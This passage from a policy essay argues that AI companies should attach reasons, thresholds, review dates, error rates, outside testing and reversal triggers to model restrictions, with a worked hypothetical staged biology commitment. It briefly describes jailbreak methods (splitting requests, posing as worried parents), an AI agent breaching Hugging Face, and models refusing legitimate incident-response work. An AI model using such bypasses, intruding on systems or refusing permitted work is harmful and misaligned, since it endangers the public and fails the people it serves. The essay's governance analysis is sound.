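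For biology, they give no estimate of expected harm. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Existing tests of AI models mostly cover the stages where information is the main obstacle. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with stabilising or spreading an agent. A model that makes planning much easier may add little risk if almost everyone still fails at those later stages, so without measuring them, a company can't calculate how much danger it would add by unblocking a biology question.

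## Commitments that would make staged relaxation trustworthy

A company can gather good evidence about a restriction and then ignore it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to loosen their restrictions were too vague to rule this out. Eight additions would make such a promise much easier to check, though each has a drawback and companies have reasonable objections to several.

### A reason, a threshold and a date

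A company should write down at launch why it is imposing a restriction and which blocks it already considers excessive. Otherwise the people who inherit the restriction won't know when it has stopped being useful. The reason should be something that can change, unlike "biology is dangerous," which will always be true. For example, "this model gives help that no other available model gives" may be false in six months.

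Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same idea to companies that withhold a model's weights, the files people need to run it on their own computers. Commey argues that the company's decision memo should define what would reopen the decision, and names four events that should prompt a review:

- A developer abroad publishes the weights of a new model.
- Running a model becomes much cheaper.
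- Users have started removing the safeguards.
- The company has failed to deliver protections it promised.

The list follows from a model in which attackers and defenders each find a substitute for the withheld AI model after a random delay. If attackers find one faster on average, withholding gives them an advantage over defenders. Withholding may still be worthwhile, because it keeps the AI model from casual criminals who would never find a substitute. The company therefore has to keep checking which substitutes are available and to whom. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, the reason for a cybersecurity restriction could disappear within half a year.

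Companies may object that giving a precise reason for a restriction would reveal to attackers what the model is good at. That is a fair argument for giving the detailed test results only to a government testing body, but a weaker one against naming the category, since attackers can find out what a model blocks by asking it.

The company should also decide what evidence it needs to relax a restriction before it sees any results. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough, or that a good one was not. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 even though its detector fell far short of the accuracy the company had said a usable one would need. The main objections to fixed thresholds are that companies can game them and that nobody can foresee what future models will do. Both are serious and are answered at length after the worked example below.

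With a review date, a restriction won't stay in place just because nobody has the job of reconsidering it. The company should promise to publish a decision by that date, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it should not promise that the decision will be to loosen the restriction.

The review date may arrive before the evidence does, and one of Commey's examples shows how little a date means by itself. Vetted defenders get a model a year before everyone else but need two years on average to put protections in place, while attackers find a substitute in three months on average. The defenders finish within the year and ahead of the attackers only 11% of the time. A company that has no evidence by the review date should say so and set a new date. If it does that twice in a row, users will reasonably start to doubt the company.

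### Both error rates, and someone else to check them

The company should report both how many harmful requests its safeguard misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. If it reports only the harmless requests blocked, a more lenient classifier can look like a more accurate one.

Publishing a miss rate for biology might encourage attackers, but outsiders already publish similar figures. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's biological safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 6.2% in November 2026. A company could publish its overall rate but keep secret which kinds of request get through, because that is the part an attacker could use.

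Outside verification is needed because a company that writes, runs and marks its own test can make almost any classifier pass. Independent tests can also reveal large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

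Outside testers have their own conflicts of interest, because they often depend on AI companies for access and income. A public body would depend on them less. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI itself called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. But a government tester can come under political pressure, so it would help to have more than one tester.

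### Taking a relaxation back, and hearing appeals

A reversal trigger is a condition, stated in advance, under which a company will restore a restriction it has relaxed. Without one, the company may leave a dangerous setting in place because customers have come to rely on it.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a good template, which is how OpenAI monitors its own training runs. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to prove the danger is real before the pause, which matters when a mistake could be irreversible.

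No such rule was in place for Fable 5 in June 2026. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. With an agreed trigger, the two sides could at least have argued about whether the jailbreak met it.

If reports of jailbreaks quickly bring restrictions back, a rival or a prankster could also file false ones to get a model restricted. The company should therefore act only on reports that it or an outside tester has reproduced, and go back one stage instead of withdrawing the model.

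Blocked users need a way to appeal, because average error rates hide harm to small groups. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's response team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. As Commey recounts, the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines.

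For such emergencies, Commey suggests a special mode for responders whose identity the provider has checked. The provider would authorise one case at a time, keep the work in an isolated workspace and review the logs afterwards. Ordinary appeals can be slower. In the earlier example, the launch classifier blocked about 200,000 biology queries. If users appealed one block in 200 and each appeal took ten minutes, the appeals would take about 170 hours of expert time, which a large AI company can afford.

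Attackers can appeal too, and they would learn something from each ruling about where the boundary lies. The company could limit this by hearing appeals only from accounts it has verified and by not explaining its decisions in detail. That would frustrate honest users, but less than having no appeal.

In the earlier model, an official who feared blame kept restrictions too long, and a company that wanted revenue dropped them too soon. A better decision-maker would have a fixed term and pay that doesn't depend on sales, and the company would judge them on both kinds of error. The published thresholds would also protect them if an attack followed a relaxation, because they could show that the classifier had passed the agreed test.

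But a person whom neither customers nor critics can influence may be unaccountable, and may know too little about how people use the product. Publishing each decision with its reasons makes the person more accountable. To help fill the gaps in the person's knowledge, the sales and safety teams should be able to give evidence, but neither should have a vote.

### What the companies have committed to

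Leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they handle the most severe risks, mostly concern when to add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had conditions for halting development. It has no matching category for conditions for relaxing safeguards.

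Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to classifiers for biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, and to "equally or more robust measures over time". Anthropic can therefore narrow Fable's biology restriction, but not so far that protection against weapons falls below the original standard. Outsiders would need the miss rate to tell whether Anthropic has kept this commitment.

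Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, asks for one. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the think tank GovAI called the reports valuable but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

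Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI is replacing parts of that version. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low. It called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

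Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that European law also requires OpenAI to consider, at least every six months, whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. Both companies therefore already have a schedule to which they could add reviews of particular restrictions.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Yes, for Fable 5 | Yes, for Astra |
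| Threshold for loosening | None at launch | None at launch |
| Review date | Risk Report every 3–6 months, not tied to a restriction | Safety reports reconsidered every 6 months, not tied to a restriction |
| Both error rates | Partly for cybersecurity, not for biology | Refusal rate on jailbreak tests, in the Astra announcement |
| Outside verification | Outside testers, but full review is rarely compulsory | Outside testers |
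| Reversal trigger | Immediate action on the most severe jailbreaks | 30-minute rule for internal training and tests |
| Appeal | Verification programmes for professionals | Users may review some paused tasks |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from senior staff |

The biggest gap is the threshold for loosening restrictions. Both companies have most of the other elements in some form, but they built them to detect growing dangers and seldom use them to check whether a restriction is still needed.

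### When a rival is less careful

A company's promise to keep a safeguard until the evidence supports loosening it may depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

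The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability or had the required safeguards. Anthropic had also promised to meet its full safety standard regardless of what other developers did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

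Anthropic now promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Otherwise, it may pause but doesn't promise to. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve, and it must publish how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

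Such clauses have a sound basis, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81% and still meet this condition. The rival might then cite some third company and drop to 60%. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

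A rival could plausibly have weak safeguards, given that breaking the safeguards on two leading models cost under $300 in July. To justify relaxing its own safeguard on those grounds, a company should have to name the task, show that the rival's model can do it with the rival's safeguards on, and restore its own safeguard if the rival fixes the problem.

GovAI's researchers feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That seems right for launch restrictions too, where a modest promise with a number in it is better than an absolute one that a company will abandon under pressure.

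Shared rules would reduce the pressure. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to show their safeguards work before taking AI past agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal did not specify the exact limit.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

A reversal trigger such as "a serious jailbreak" is useful only if people agree on what counts as serious. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. OpenAI said in September that it was also working with others on a common rating. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model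 Forum, an industry body, proposed one modelled on CVSS, the standard score for software vulnerabilities.

The severity scale is a flawed trigger for relaxing restrictions because a jailbreak's score can fall without anyone fixing it. Anthropic measures severity against what other tools can already do, a baseline that IT Brief New Zealand describes as shifting. A lower score makes sense for an old flaw like Log4Shell, which every scanner now finds. But if a rival released a capable model with poor safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable would also score lower. The scale would then work like a competitor clause, without the approval and public disclosure that Anthropic and OpenAI attach to theirs.

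The company could avoid this by publishing two scores, one against the tools available when it loosened the restriction and one against the tools available now. Until the next review, the first score would determine whether the reversal is triggered. The company would also have to set the trigger below the top severity level, because reversing the relaxation at that level would be too late. Anthropic's example of the top level is a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cause devastation at power grids or banks.

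The draft covers only cybersecurity, so a company that wanted to use it for biology would need a separate version.

### A model commitment for biology

The following commitment is hypothetical. A company launches a model that blocks nearly all biology. The company explains that the model might help a trained biologist plan an attack, that the company doesn't yet know how much, and that it considers most blocks on health questions excessive. At every stage, it blocks all users from work on making germs more dangerous or producing toxins in quantity.

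| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opens | Health and textbook questions, for everyone | Professional research, for vetted institutions | Most professional research, for everyone |
| Review date | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 240 |
| Harmful test requests missed | At most 4 of 1,000 | At most 4 of 1,000 | At most 8 of 3,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | At most 2% | At most 5% | At most 5% |
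| Extra test | None | No fake application accepted out of 60 | No jailbreak of level 3 or above in 500 hours of attempts |

The company adds these rules:

1. An outside body writes the harmful requests, including disguised ones, and keeps them secret. The company gets two attempts at each review, with new requests each time, and publishes both results.
2. If the model passes, the stage opens. If the company misses a review date, nothing opens, but the outside body publishes whatever results it has.
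3. After each relaxation, the outside body tests the model every month with 1,000 new harmful requests. Ten or more misses, or a reproduced jailbreak of level 3 or above, return the model to the previous stage within 24 hours.
4. The company may delay or reverse a stage at any time because of a new danger. The delay ends after 30 days unless the outside body agrees that the evidence supports it.
5. A new model inherits its predecessor's stage only after passing the tests for that stage.

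The thresholds allow for chance. With four misses in 1,000, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate on such requests is below 1%. With eight misses in 3,000, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5%. Stage 3 has this stricter standard because its answers could do more damage. If all 60 fake applications fail, fewer than about 5% of similar ones should succeed.

The reversal trigger is looser than the threshold for opening a stage, so that the model doesn't switch back and forth in response to small variations. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.2% of harmful requests would almost never reach ten misses by chance, while one with a true miss rate of 2% would do so more than 99% of the time.

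These rates alone would not make the model safe, because attackers can keep trying. The company also needs to monitor use and close accounts that are repeatedly flagged.

Suppose first that things go well. On day 60, the model misses two harmful requests and blocks 1.4% of harmless ones, so Stage 1 opens. On day 120, one of the 60 fake applicants passes vetting with a borrowed university email address. The company starts phoning institutions to confirm who has applied, and rejects all 60 when the test is repeated. Vetted laboratories get access on day 141, three weeks late. On day 240, the model misses five of 3,000 harmful requests and blocks 3.8% of harmless ones, and the testers find no serious jailbreak, so Stage 3 opens. Biologists have waited eight months for this, but they knew throughout what the company was waiting for.

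In the bad outcome, Stage 1 also opens on day 60, after a test with three misses. Attackers then discover that the classifier allows requests it should block if they pose as worried parents asking about a sick child. The outside body sees the trick on a public forum and includes it in the next monthly test, in which the model misses 14 requests. The launch restriction returns within a day. Patients can't ask about their blood tests for three weeks, until a retrained classifier passes a new test with two misses.

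Vetted laboratories still get access on day 120, but on day 240 the model misses 19 of 3,000 requests, then 16 on the second attempt. The company publishes both results, keeps Stage 3 closed and sets a new review for day 330. It has kept its promise, even though most biologists don't get what they hoped for.

If the company had only promised to narrow the restriction "as soon as possible", it could have announced the same fall in blocks on day 60 in both cases, and nobody outside the company would have heard about the 14 misses.

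### Companies can game a published threshold

If a company must reach a certain test score before it can sell more of its product, it has a reason to reach that score in the easiest way. It could train the classifier on the test questions, choose easy questions, or decide after the classifier misses a request that the request was harmless. Any of these could make a dangerous relaxation look well supported, which may be worse than having no test.

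Test questions leak even when nobody intends to cheat. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a private test from 20 more recent flaws. A leak in ExploitBench would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, but a leak in a classifier test would make a model look safer than it is.

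Repeated testing is a less obvious way to cheat. A classifier that really misses 1% of harmful requests has about a 3% chance of passing the Stage 1 test by luck. The chance of passing at least once rises to about 6% with two attempts and 25% with ten private ones.

The model commitment deals with these problems by keeping the questions secret, having outsiders write new ones each time, and limiting the number of attempts. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private. The threshold can be public because an attacker learns nothing useful from "at most four of 1,000".

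The company will still work hardest on whatever the test measures. Outside testers broke Fable 5.1's safeguards by splitting attacks into harmless-looking pieces, and a company could pass a test made only of single requests without fixing that weakness. The outside body must therefore be free to add new kinds of attack, which makes the test less predictable for the company. Even with that drawback, a published threshold is harder to game than an unpublished one, which the company can choose after seeing the results.

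### Fixed rules cannot foresee new capabilities

Anthropic's experience supports this objection. In October 2024, the company stopped using tests specified in advance to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. It explained in the policy's changelog that such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed often. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

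OpenAI similarly said of GPT-5.6 Sol that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The break-in at Hugging Face was a damaging example of failed foresight. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

A fixed rule could therefore require a company to open a stage just as it discovers a danger that the test doesn't cover, so the model commitment lets the company delay or reverse a stage for a new reason. But if the company could delay without limit, the original problem would return, since a nervous or lazy company could always find a reason. The 30-day limit means the company has to produce evidence that persuades someone else.

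The company can change the thresholds too, as long as it does so before seeing the next results and publishes the old measure alongside the new one for at least one review. Users could then see whether the model passed because it had improved or because the standard had changed.

The objection is also weaker for a launch restriction than for a safety framework. Anthropic's policy has to cover abilities that no model has yet, perhaps years ahead. A company that restricts a model's help with biology at launch has already tested that model and needs thresholds for only the next few months. If it can't say what evidence over that period would lead it to relax the restriction, it doesn't know enough to promise that the restriction is temporary.
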